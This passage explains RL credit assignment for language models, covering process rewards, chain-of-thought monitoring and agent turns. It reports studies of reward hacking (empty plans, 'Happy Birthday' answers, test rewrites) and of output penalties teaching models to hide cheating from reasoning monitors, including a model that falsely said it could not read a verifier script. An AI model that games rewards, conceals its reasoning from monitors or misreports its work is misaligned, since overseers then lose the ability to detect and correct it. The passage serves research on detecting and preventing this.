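Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues, then used it to train three base models on about 8,000 maths problems. They compared process rewards alone, correct-answer rewards alone, and process rewards on all problems with correct-answer rewards added on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

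| Base model | Before training | Process rewards (min-form) | Correct-answer rewards | Mixture (min-form) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Sum-form training collapsed at step 25, with or without the correct-answer rewards. By step 80, its average accuracy was around 30 per cent, well below the untrained model's. Min-form runs stayed stable for at least 200 steps, and those with process rewards reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30 per cent as many steps as runs with correct-answer rewards.

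The final accuracies come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show how accuracy changed afterwards. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixture's lead comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where the mixture scored 82.5 per cent and each alternative scored 60.0. Across the other four benchmarks, the mixture and both alternatives averaged between 45.3 and 46.0 per cent. For the other two base models, the mixture's lead is spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

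### The model decides where a step ends

Min-form training with process rewards alone also failed at about step 270, when the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward kept rising. Something similar happened in every run without correct-answer rewards. Cheng and colleagues describe three exploits from their experiments.

The first is thinking without solving, which sum-form credit encourages. When asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, the model wrote seven well-organised steps about which identities to use, ending with a step to add up the results, but never calculated anything. Plans like this score well because they contain few claims that could be wrong.

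The second exploit is to write the whole solution as one step. The software started a new step at every blank line, so the model learned to stop writing them. The incentive came from an early version of the baseline, which subtracted the average step reward of the other responses once per step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and a response's transformed rewards total 0.5. The response's advantage at the start is 0.5 − 5 × 0.1 = 0 if it is written as five steps, but 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if it is written as one. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by a constant maximum length.

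In the third exploit, the model wrote no solution steps and answered maths problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a polite opening doesn't depend on whether the response ends there. This was the most common failure with process rewards alone, and long training runs ended in it.

The last two exploits are possible because the model decides where each step ends, so it controls the number of scores as well as the text being scored. If each step adds reward, the model can write more steps, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If each step reduces the reward, it can merge them, and if any step might contain an error, it can stop early to avoid making one. Dividing the text into fixed-length segments would prevent the model from merging steps, but it would still decide when to stop.

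The model doesn't benefit from stopping early on problems that have correct-answer rewards. Adding these rewards to 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to keep min-form training about as stable as training on correct answers alone. This protection depends on the balance between process and correct-answer rewards. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a mixed run, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, highly repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. Treating such responses as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

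### Scores that reward style or evasion

Adding up step scores is only part of the problem. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train policies from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems. They gave each response a single score, so that extra steps couldn't earn extra reward, and didn't reward correct answers.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model using a process reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, whose score for the last step served as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. On unseen problems, the average score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.64 after it. When they rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.47. They conclude that about 43 per cent of the gain came from style. Rephrasing ordinary solutions barely changed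 the scores that a larger Skywork model gave them, which supports this interpretation.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored each step, and the reward was the lowest of these scores, as in PURE. Within 100 training steps, the policy reached a perfect reward by always giving the same one-sentence reply, which said that it would solve the problem step by step. Its accuracy was zero, but the reply contained no error for the scoring model to penalise.

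An attack that optimised the text directly gave a different ranking. Adding 100 tokens chosen to raise the score increased the small Skywork model's score for flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, but the same attack failed on the Qwen model. Resistance to adversarial text therefore didn't predict resistance to exploitation by a policy during training. However, the training conditions were hard for any reward, because a model of 1.5 billion parameters can solve almost none of these problems and so had little chance of raising its reward through correct solutions.

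### Whether process rewards are worth the trouble

DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts when it published its reasoning model R1 in 2025. It said that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that their correctness is hard to judge at scale, and that a learned scoring model leads to reward hacking and needs resource-intensive retraining. The blank-line exploit illustrates the difficulty of defining steps, and the birthday greetings illustrate reward hacking.

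*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) had more success by tying the step scores to the final answer. Its model estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ goes irrecoverably wrong given that the earlier steps were sound. The step's reward is $\log(1 - h_t)$, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole response is correct. If two steps have error probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, their rewards are −0.11 and −0.22, and the total is $\log 0.72$. No step's reward can be positive, so adding extra steps can't raise the total.

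They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without any correct-answer rewards. Its average accuracy across six benchmarks was 48.5 per cent, compared with 42.2 for PURE and 36.9 for an ordinary process reward model under the same condition. PURE with correct-answer rewards reached 46.7. With the ordinary process reward model, rewards again rose while the trained model's outputs became repetitive and less accurate. But several of the benchmarks are small, and part of the lead comes from AIME 2024, where the new method solved five more problems than PURE.

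Zhang and colleagues derive their rewards from potential-based shaping, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this experiment because their potential isn't zero at the end of a response. If it were zero and correct answers earned no separate reward, every response would have the same total reward and the policy would have nothing to learn from. The policy instead learns from the final potential, a learned estimate of the outcome. The method divides that estimate among the steps, so its safety depends on how accurate the estimate remains during training.

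There is also a theoretical argument that step labels may be unnecessary. Jia and colleagues consider a fixed dataset of $N$ episodes in which the learner sees only each episode's total reward. The learner looks for a function $\hat r$ that scores individual steps so that the scores add up to the observed totals, and then trains on those scores as if they were real step labels. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error in the expected total reward of any policy $\pi$ is at most a constant times

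$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ visits any state-action pair more often than the policy that collected the data. The data needed to learn from real step labels also grows with $C$, so learning from outcome labels requires more data by at most a factor polynomial in $H$. Even so, doubling the number of steps can require eight times as much data for the same guarantee.

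The result is surprising because matching totals seems to require data on whole episodes. Suppose there are 20 steps with two options each, the data contains both options equally often, and the state records only the step number. A policy that always picks the first option picks it twice as often as it appears in the data at each step, so $C = 2$. But the policy's one episode is about a million times as common under the policy as in the data. The proof avoids this factor of a million by using states that different episodes share. If the learner's errors before and after a shared state were large, they couldn't cancel out in every combination of beginnings and endings.

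In text, different beginnings never lead to the same state, because the state contains everything written so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for token-level language models, $C$ is then essentially as large as the ratio for whole episodes. The comparison with step labels still holds in the worst case, but both guarantees may require an impractical amount of data. The theorem also assumes that step labels are the true rewards, so it doesn't address whether a policy can exploit a learned scoring model. It is consistent with PURE's faster learning because it limits how much data a learner needs in principle. Jia and colleagues attribute any gap seen in practice to the training algorithms.

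## Pressure on the reasoning when only the answer is judged

Process rewards deliberately put pressure on a model's reasoning. Many developers would rather leave the reasoning alone so they can use it as evidence of what the model is doing. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its output, sometimes includes an explicit statement that the model is about to cheat. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag it.

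In 2025, OpenAI researchers showed that training against a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can backfire, because the model may keep misbehaving but stop revealing it in the reasoning. They proposed training only against monitors that see just the output. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) show that this doesn't fully protect the reasoning, because training also changes text that the judge doesn't read. They use the term "feedback spillover" for cases where a penalty on some property of the output also suppresses that property in the reasoning.

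### How the penalty reaches the reasoning

Suppose a response consists of reasoning $z$ followed by output $o$. The reward is a task reward minus a penalty, and both depend only on the output:

$$R(o) = R_{\text{task}}(o) - P(o)$$

With $g_t$ again standing for the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(R_{\text{task}}(o) - P(o)\big)\left(\sum_{t \in z} g_t + \sum_{t \in o} g_t\right)\right]$$

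Multiplying this out gives four terms, including

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[P(o) \sum_{t \in z} g_t\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bar P(z) \sum_{t \in z} g_t\right]$$

Here $\bar P(z)$ is the average penalty of the outputs that follow reasoning $z$. On average, the reasoning gets the same update as if a judge had read it and given it the penalty $\bar P(z)$. The term disappears only if the reasoning has no effect on the expected penalty.

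More accurate credit assignment doesn't solve this problem. Uniform credit gives the reasoning the same advantage as the output, but even a perfect estimate of each reasoning token's credit would include its effect on the later penalty.

In the coding example, consider only the episodes in which the agent rewrites the test, so that every episode passes. Suppose the agent now writes out its reasoning before the edit, stating its plan openly half the time and staying vague the other half. In its final report, it admits the rewrite 80 per cent of the time after open reasoning and 20 per cent after vague reasoning. A judge reads only the report and deducts 1 for an admission, perhaps because the developer told it to mark down any sign of cheating.

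The average reward is then 0.2 after open reasoning and 0.8 after vague reasoning. With a baseline of 0.5, the average advantage is −0.3 for open reasoning and +0.3 for vague reasoning. Training therefore makes the agent's reasoning less open, even though the judge never sees it, and the agent keeps rewriting the test.

Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so reasoning that looks acceptable can make an acceptable-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces that reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this **conditional spillover**.

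**Parametric spillover** happens because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the report. It can occur even if the reasoning tokens contribute nothing to the update. Suppose one parameter shifts the log-odds of mentioning the rewrite by the same amount in both parts. If training on the report lowers this parameter by 2, the chance that the reasoning mentions the rewrite falls from 50 to 12 per cent.

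### Reward targeting and Mind and Face

Reward targeting blocks conditional spillover by deleting the penalty from the reasoning tokens' part of the update:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{task}}(o)\sum_{t \in z} g_t + \big(R_{\text{task}}(o) - P(o)\big)\sum_{t \in o} g_t\right]$$

In the coding example, every episode has a task reward of 1. If the baseline for the reasoning tokens is the average task reward, their advantage is zero whether the reasoning is open or vague.

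The resulting update is no longer the gradient of the total reward, because it leaves out one later reward when updating the reasoning. This is a drawback when avoiding the penalty takes planning. If a judge penalises confusing answers, for example, reward targeting gives the model no direct credit for planning a clear one.

Mind and Face, which Daniel Kokotajlo first proposed as "Shoggoth + Face", blocks parametric spillover by using two models. The mind writes the reasoning, and the face reads it and writes the output. They have separate weights, so what the face learns about avoiding the penalty doesn't change the mind. But if the mind is still trained on the full reward, it will learn to write reasoning that leads the face to acceptable outputs.

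| Method | Does the penalty enter the reasoning's update? | Do reasoning and output share weights? | Route left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Reward targeting | No | Yes | Parametric |
| Mind and Face | Yes | No | Conditional |
| Both remedies | No | No | Neither |

The last row applies to a single response. In a longer episode, the mind may also read the face's earlier outputs, and text passed between turns can carry encoded information even when training sends no credit back.

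### Three experiments

Drori and colleagues tested the remedies in three environments. In each, the reward combined a task score of 1 or 0 with a penalty when a check found some property in the output. They applied the same check to the reasoning but did not use the result in training. The table gives approximate averages over ten runs. "Detection" is how often the check found the property in the reasoning, so a low number after training with the penalty is a sign of spillover.

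| Environment | Reward, penalty only | Detection, penalty only | Reward, both remedies | Detection, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, penalty for a word | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Terminal, penalty from a judge | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Polynomials | High | Near 0 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Hinted questions | High | Low | Near 0 | Similar to training without a penalty |

In the terminal task, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer by running a Python script. Drori and colleagues randomised the correct answer, so the only reliable way to pass was to read it from the script. One version penalised the word "verifier", which the prompt used to refer to the script. The other used a language model to judge whether the output mentioned reading the script's code.

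With the word penalty, "verifier" disappeared from the reasoning while the model kept passing. But a model can stop using a word and still describe its plan in other terms. The judge version is better evidence of concealment, though its effect was smaller in absolute terms. The judge detected the behaviour in the reasoning only 17 per cent of the time without a penalty, and 6 per cent with one. With both remedies, detection was at least as high as without the penalty.

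An earlier research note from the same group, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), describes a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B. With the judge penalty, most outputs included a claim that the model couldn't read the script, although it was reading the script in the same turn. The penalised runs passed 11 percentage points less often than the others, possibly because hiding the behaviour made the task harder. However, one run, extended from 10,000 to 40,000 episodes, passed 87 per cent of the time, above the 82.6 per cent average of the shorter runs, and the judge's score for its reasoning fell to 0.05. One run isn't enough to conclude that the drop in pass rate always disappears with longer training, but it is a reason not to rely on that drop as protection against obfuscation.

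In a comment on the note, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that the hack was easy and probably needed little or no reasoning. He also pointed out that training on a single task lets a model learn narrow rules for that task. The later paper found spillover in more environments, but these are all simple compared with the mixture of tasks used to train a commercial model.

### A dispute about polynomials

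In the second environment, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial of degree 4 to 8. The penalty applied if the output contained the derivative in fully expanded form. The model can avoid writing that form by using the product rule. For example, the derivative of $(x-1)^2(x+2)^2$ is

$$2(x-1)(x+2)^2 + 2(x-1)^2(x+2) = 2(x-1)(x+2)(2x+1)$$

The expanded form, $4x^3 + 6x^2 - 6x - 4$, never appears. The prompt included worked examples of this method, but the model didn't use it before training. After training with the penalty, the expanded derivative almost vanished from its reasoning too.

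One reader objected that this isn't concealment and that the penalty worked. On this view, the unwanted behaviour is writing the expanded derivative, so if the derivative doesn't appear, the behaviour hasn't occurred. By contrast, a model that reads an answer from a script without mentioning it has still read the answer.

The researchers agreed, and now describe the experiment as a case in which judging only the output greatly changed the kind of reasoning the model did. They clarified this in the conference version of the paper and regretted the confusion that the word "obfuscate" in the title might cause. The experiment still supports their claim that a penalty on the output can change the reasoning, but the evidence for concealment has to come from the other two environments.

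### When the remedies cost too much

In the third environment, Drori and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B questions with randomised answers, along with a hint that revealed the answer, for example by attributing it to a professor. A language model judged whether the output mentioned the hint. Training with the penalty made Qwen3-4B mention the hint much less often in its reasoning, although it still took its answer from the hint.

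Reward targeting and Mind and Face each preserved more mentions of the hint in the reasoning, but lowered the reward somewhat. Using both kept mentions at about the level of training without a penalty, but the reward fell close to zero. Since the reward combines the task score with the penalty, the model may have given wrong answers, kept mentioning the hint in its output, or both. In each case, it failed to learn what the developer asked for. The paper's abstract says that the remedies improve the trade-off between monitorability and task performance, but given this result, that claim holds in only two of the three environments.

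A model can also fail to mention a hint it used even when mentioning it carries no penalty. Exame's news article *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. According to the same article, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava caution that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, they found that more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test were faithful by other measures. This is less of a concern for Drori and colleagues' experiment. No valid argument leads to a random answer, so reasoning that reaches one without mentioning the hint has left out the real reason.

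### Reasoning that the task requires

In these experiments, the model could leave the penalised content out of its reasoning and still complete the task. Drori and colleagues say their results are consistent with earlier findings that models don't seem to obfuscate reasoning they need for a task. In the obfuscation they observed, the model either omitted steps it didn't need to write down or claimed to have used one method when it had clearly used another.

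The policy gradient helps explain the difference. Suppose the coding agent needs to work out its test rewrite in writing, and vague reasoning reduces its pass rate from 100 to 30 per cent. If the agent still admits the rewrite in its reports at the same rates, the average reward is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 after open reasoning and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 after vague reasoning. Training now favours open reasoning, because vague reasoning lowers the task reward by more (0.7) than it lowers the penalty (0.6).

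A larger penalty could still discourage necessary reasoning. If the judge deducted 2 instead of 1, the averages would be −0.6 and −0.1, and training would favour vague reasoning again. But the agent would fail most of its tasks, which a developer is more likely to notice than a sentence missing from its reasoning. The greater danger is misconduct that takes little thought, such as reading an answer from a file.

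### Hiding the reasoning from graders

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for the safety of its largest training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This prevents a grader from penalising the reasoning for its content, but both conditional and parametric spillover can still occur, because neither requires the grader to read the reasoning.

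Graders meant to judge only the answer can be shown the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that some graders could see the reasoning while OpenAI was training recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of episodes. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models. OpenAI concluded that its accident was unlikely to have done substantial damage, and the review mostly agrees. The review describes it as very plausible that spillover from ordinary output training matters more. Training on text from earlier models whose reasoning was already hard to monitor might also matter more.

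Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), provides some contrary evidence. In a small training run where the grader could see the reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see it, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to help considerably, but a grader that specifically penalises signs of hacking in the output, as in the terminal experiment, might still cause spillover.

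OpenAI's findings have become less reassuring. Its earlier study, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, found that reinforcement learning at the largest scales then in use didn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. In November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning can increase a model's ability to control what its reasoning looks like. The researchers describe this ability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor.

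Developers can also try to restore monitorability after it has declined. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a later training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. In one test, they followed other researchers' recipe to train a customer-support model that conceals product defects, then applied the new stage. They report that the model had denied the defect in 55.6 per cent of cases where there was one, but did so in only 24.5 per cent after the new stage. The share of these denials that a monitor caught rose from 39.5 to 93.1 per cent.

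It is less clear how well this would work against spillover. If a penalty has already removed an admission from the coding agent's report, reasoning that also omits the admission can still predict the report well. The reward would help more if it also measured how well the reasoning predicts the agent's edit, because the reasoning would then have to include which file the agent will change.

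## Treating turns and tool calls as actions

An agent that works over many turns chooses commands as well as tokens, so a developer can assign credit to a whole turn according to how much it changed the expected score. Unlike a token, a turn ends with a reply from the environment, which can be random and can depend on things the agent can't see. The reply also becomes part of the model's context, although the model didn't write it.

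### The turn-level model

At the start of turn $k$, the environment is in a state that the agent sees only in part. The hidden part might include files the agent hasn't opened or the load on a server. The agent has only its context $h_k$, which contains the task, its own earlier responses and the replies to them. Its action $a_k$ is a complete response, including any tool call. The environment then moves to a new state and sends a reply $o_{k+1}$, and the context grows:

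$$h_{k+1} = (h_k, a_k, o_{k+1})$$

Zhang describes agents this way, as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), meaning a decision process with hidden state. Every token in a turn shares the turn's advantage, $A_k$, so the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k A_k \sum_{t \in a_k} g_t\right]$$

Within a response, choosing a token settles the next state, so the token's credit is simply the change in value. After a tool call, the credit has to average over the possible replies:

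$$A_k = \mathbb{E}\left[r_k + V(h_{k+1}) \mid h_k, a_k\right] - V(h_k)$$

Suppose an agent always searches an issue tracker at a given point in a task, and the search times out one time in four. The agent's chance of success is 0.7 after a search that works and 0.3 after a timeout, so it is 0.6 before the search. The value changes by +0.1 if the search works and −0.3 if it times out, but the search's true credit is zero. Training on the observed change still gives the right update on average, but with added noise.

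Hidden state also makes it harder to judge a decision by its result. As Zhang points out, calling the wrong service may have been the best choice given what the agent knew. A call that gathers information can be worthwhile even if it finds nothing.

### Keeping tool output out of the loss

Training software usually stores an episode as one sequence of tokens, and the model can compute a probability for every token, including those a tool returned. The software therefore needs a mask, a list of ones and zeros that removes the tool's tokens from the loss. Without the mask, each of those tokens would add its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability to the policy gradient.

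This extra term doesn't average out. If the environment sends reply $o$ with probability $P(o)$, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid h, a)\right] = \sum_o P(o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid h, a)$$

For the model's own tokens, $P$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the same and the sum is zero. For tool output they differ, and the sum points in the direction that improves the model's predictions of that output. A positive advantage would train the model to imitate the output, and a negative one would train it to assign the output lower probability.

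These updates can also be large, because the model often assigns a low probability to tool output. With an advantage of −1/2, a returned token that the model gave a 2 per cent probability would have its logit pushed by −0.49, compared with −0.05 for a token that the model itself wrote with 90 per cent probability. In successful episodes, the model would learn to produce text such as "1 passed", which might then appear in its own reports.

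The mask must also apply wherever the software counts tokens. Suppose the coding agent writes 100 tokens and reads a 300-token test file. If GRPO divided the loss by all 400 tokens, each token the agent wrote would get a quarter of its proper weight. A failing agent could then reduce its penalty by opening long files.

In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train search agents with code based on the open-source project Search-R1. Their notation includes the environment's reply in the action, but they mask the retrieved text, so training treats only the model's own text as its choice.

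### Turn credit in the coding example

Reading the test leaves the coding agent's chance of success at 1/2. The edit determines the score, and the report can't change it.

| Turn | A (honest repair) | B (rewrites test) | C or D (failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test (20 tokens) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit a file (60 tokens) | +1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Report (20 tokens) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact turn credit identifies the decisive call and gives the other 40 tokens no credit, but it can't separate the choice of file from the quality of the edit. In A, the token that names the source file gets +1/2, although its exact token credit is −1/6. In C and D, it gets −1/2. Since one repair in three succeeds, these values average to −1/6, so the update is correct in expectation but noisier than with exact token credit.

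With a single score for the whole episode, the problem grows with the number of turns. Zhang reports that agents trained with RAGEN, a system for training agents over many turns, settled into safe, repetitive behaviour when they received only sparse feedback on the episode, a failure the RAGEN paper calls the "echo trap". Zhang attributes this to a gradient too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. He treats the failure as evidence from one study rather than a general law, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the gradients of different actions are correlated.

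### A critic for turns and a policy for tokens

One way to estimate turn credit is to learn it. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, train a critic, a model that predicts future reward, to judge complete turns. The policy still writes one token at a time. The critic has two outputs:

$$Q(h_k, a_k) \approx r_k + \gamma V(h_{k+1}), \qquad V(h_k) \approx \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[Q(h_k, a)\right]$$

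$Q$ predicts the return after a particular response, and $V$ averages $Q$ over responses from the current policy. The advantage is $Q - V$, and every token in the turn receives it. An optional token-level baseline reduces the noise further.

Because the critic is trained to match each prediction to the next one, information about the final score has to travel backwards through the episode. In the coding example, it crosses three turns instead of 100 tokens. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper limit on the critic's squared error that is larger for a token-level critic than for a turn-level one by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum length of a turn. With 64 tokens and a discount factor of 0.95, that factor is 7.6. These are worst-case limits, so the actual errors could differ by much less.

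The critic can also learn from old episodes, which PPO discards. Training $Q$ requires only a context, a response and what followed, regardless of which version of the policy generated the response.

ArCHer's best-known result comes from Twenty Questions, in which the agent has to identify one of 157 words and loses a point for each question. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to raise its average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. This hundredfold saving can't be credited to turn-level credit assignment alone, because ArCHer also reused its data. PPO didn't, and it improved stably only with at least 1,024 new episodes for each update. Most of the experiments used GPT-2, which has about 100 million parameters.

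### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) avoids a critic. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, observed that agents attempting the same task often pass through the same state, such as a page of search results. An agent that goes in circles can return to one several times. GiGPO collects every action taken from that state and compares what followed:

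$$A^S(a_k) = \frac{R_k - \operatorname{mean}(\text{returns from the same state})}{F}$$

Here $R_k$ is the discounted return from turn $k$ onwards, and $F$ is either the standard deviation of those returns or 1. *State2State* (2026), which uses GiGPO as one of its training methods, writes the final advantage as $A^E + \omega A^S$, where $A^E$ is the usual comparison between whole episodes, $A^S$ is the comparison between turns, and $\omega$ is the weight on $A^S$.

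Feng and colleagues illustrate this with WebShop, a simulated shopping site. One agent clicks the second item on a results page, sees that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. Another clicks "next page" on the same results page and never finds the product. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for the purchase, the three clicks on the results page have returns of 0.86, 0.95 and 0. Subtracting their mean gives +0.25 for the second item, +0.35 for the first and −0.60 for "next page".

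The wrong click still gets positive credit, since the agent recovered from it. It ranks below the right click only because of discounting.

GiGPO doesn't recover the exact turn credits in the coding example either. All four episodes start in the same state, so it compares their returns. Without discounting and with $F = 1$, it gives the reading turn a step advantage of +1/2 in A and B and −1/2 in C and D. The edit gets the same advantages, and only the report gets zero. GiGPO subtracts the average for the state before the action from the episode's eventual return, so the credit still includes luck from later turns. Here the errors for reading cancel across the four episodes because all four agents read the test in the same way.

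Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and report that GiGPO's success rate exceeded GRPO's by more than 12 percentage points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and by more than 9 points on WebShop. GiGPO looks for repeated states in episodes already collected, so it added less than 0.002 per cent to the training time. When no state repeats, it has nothing to compare and assigns credit only for the episode as a whole.

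### When the text can't settle the credit

Matching states by their text can fail if the text omits part of the state. Zhang gives an example in which the record isn't enough to determine even whether an action's credit is positive or negative.

Suppose an agent can either restart a server or clear its cache. The server has crashed half the time, but the record doesn't include whether it has. The agent restarts the server when it has crashed and clears the cache otherwise, and it always succeeds. The table shows two worlds that would produce this record, with the results the agent never saw in brackets.

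| State of the server | World 1: restart | World 1: clear cache | World 2: restart | World 2: clear cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 1 | (0) | 1 | (1) |
| Running | (1) | 1 | (0) | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

On average, restarting is better by 1/2 in World 1 and worse by 1/2 in World 2. In both worlds, the record contains the same text, the same actions and a score of 1 every time, so more data of this kind wouldn't help tell them apart.

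The problem in the example arises because the agent's choice depends on something missing from the record. Ordinary policy-gradient training mostly avoids this, because the software samples each action using only the context it gave the model. So, given the same complete context, agents that restart the server and agents that clear the cache face crashed servers equally often. The problem occurs when the record omits part of what the model saw, or when training compares actions taken from different contexts.

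GiGPO can compare the clicks of two agents looking at the same results page, even if one has already opened and rejected three of the items. If that agent's context includes this history, its next click is more likely to be right, and the comparison credits the click with some of the benefit of the earlier search.

A more reliable way to compare two actions is to restore the environment to a saved copy, try both and average the difference in score. Zhang proves that this is unbiased if both branches start from the same full state and then use the same policy, scoring and sources of randomness. A developer can do this for a self-contained software project, but not for a live website. Some methods instead use a language model to predict what would have happened after a different action. Zhang classes the result as an estimate relative to that model. Developers should check this estimate against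 real reruns before treating it as the action's causal effect.

### Comparing shell commands by their structure

States rarely repeat for command-line agents, because almost every command prints something different. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026) compares commands instead of states. Its method, A³, parses each command into a syntax tree and reduces the tree to a sequence of symbols for the program's name, control structure and normalised arguments. The distance between two commands is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence.

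A³ groups similar commands, or short runs of commands, and adds three kinds of credit:

- The episode term compares an episode's score with the median for the same task.
- The command term compares it with the average score of other episodes that used similar commands at the same turn.
- The tree term compares the average score after choosing one kind of command with the average for all episodes that had a similar history up to that point. It also includes a discounted share of the same comparison at later turns.

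The command term doesn't reward choosing a good command. Suppose four episodes search a file. The two that use one program succeed, and the two that use another fail. Each episode scores the same as the other episode in its group, so the command term is zero for all four. The tree term gives +1/2 to the first choice of program and −1/2 to the second.

Ignoring most of a command's details makes matches more common, but the details can matter. If the coding agent uses the same editing program in all four episodes and only the path and the new text differ, A³ may place the edits in one group. The tree term is then zero, and the method can't distinguish rewriting the test from editing the source code. Su and Wen acknowledge that commands with similar structure can have different effects because of paths, options or file contents.

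They trained Qwen3-14B on a mixture of command-line tasks, with at most six turns per episode. Without the command and tree terms, the method assigns uniform credit across the episode, which allows a fairly direct comparison.

| Credit used | Text answers | File edits | Tasks with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode only | 39.0 | 30.7 | 10.9 |
| Episode and tree | 38.2 | 32.9 | 17.2 |
| Episode and command | 42.5 | 30.6 | 22.0 |
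| All three | 44.5 | 38.1 | 21.9 |

The numbers are percentages of exact matches. The full method compared sequences of up to three commands. With sequences of up to two, it scored 29.8 on text answers, well below the version with no turn-level credit. Either the method is very sensitive to this setting or the results vary a lot between training runs.

On a harder set of tasks that the model hadn't trained on, A³ scored 22.9 per cent with six turns, while GiGPO scored 27.1. A³'s lead in the headline results on these tasks depends on an additional tool that selects useful files for the model before it starts. With that tool, A³ scored 29.9.

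### Combining turn and token credit

ArCHer's basic version, GiGPO and A³ all give the tokens within a turn the same credit. *VETTA*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), estimates credit for turns and tokens separately and then combines them. One critic produces two values, the expected return before each turn and the expected return before each token. The software calculates advantages along both sequences, passing from the last token of one response to the first token of the next and skipping the tool output in between. For token $j$ of turn $k$, the result is

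$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}} - \overline{A^{\text{tok}}_k}\right)$$

The bar denotes the average over the turn's tokens. Subtracting it makes the token adjustments sum to zero within each turn, so the turn advantage alone sets the average credit.

In episode A of the coding example, suppose the file name is the first token of the edit and the token that determines whether the repair works comes ten tokens later. VETTA calculates token advantages from the full return. With an accurate critic, these are 1/2 for the file name, 2/3 for each of the next ten tokens and 0 for the other 49, which come after the repair is certain to work. With $\alpha = 1$ and a turn advantage of 1/2, the combined credits are about +0.88, +1.05 and +0.38, respectively.

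Combining the two components doesn't weaken the exploit. Both estimate the same gradient, so adding them roughly doubles the average push towards naming the test file, from 0.125 to 0.248. A lower learning rate can undo this doubling.

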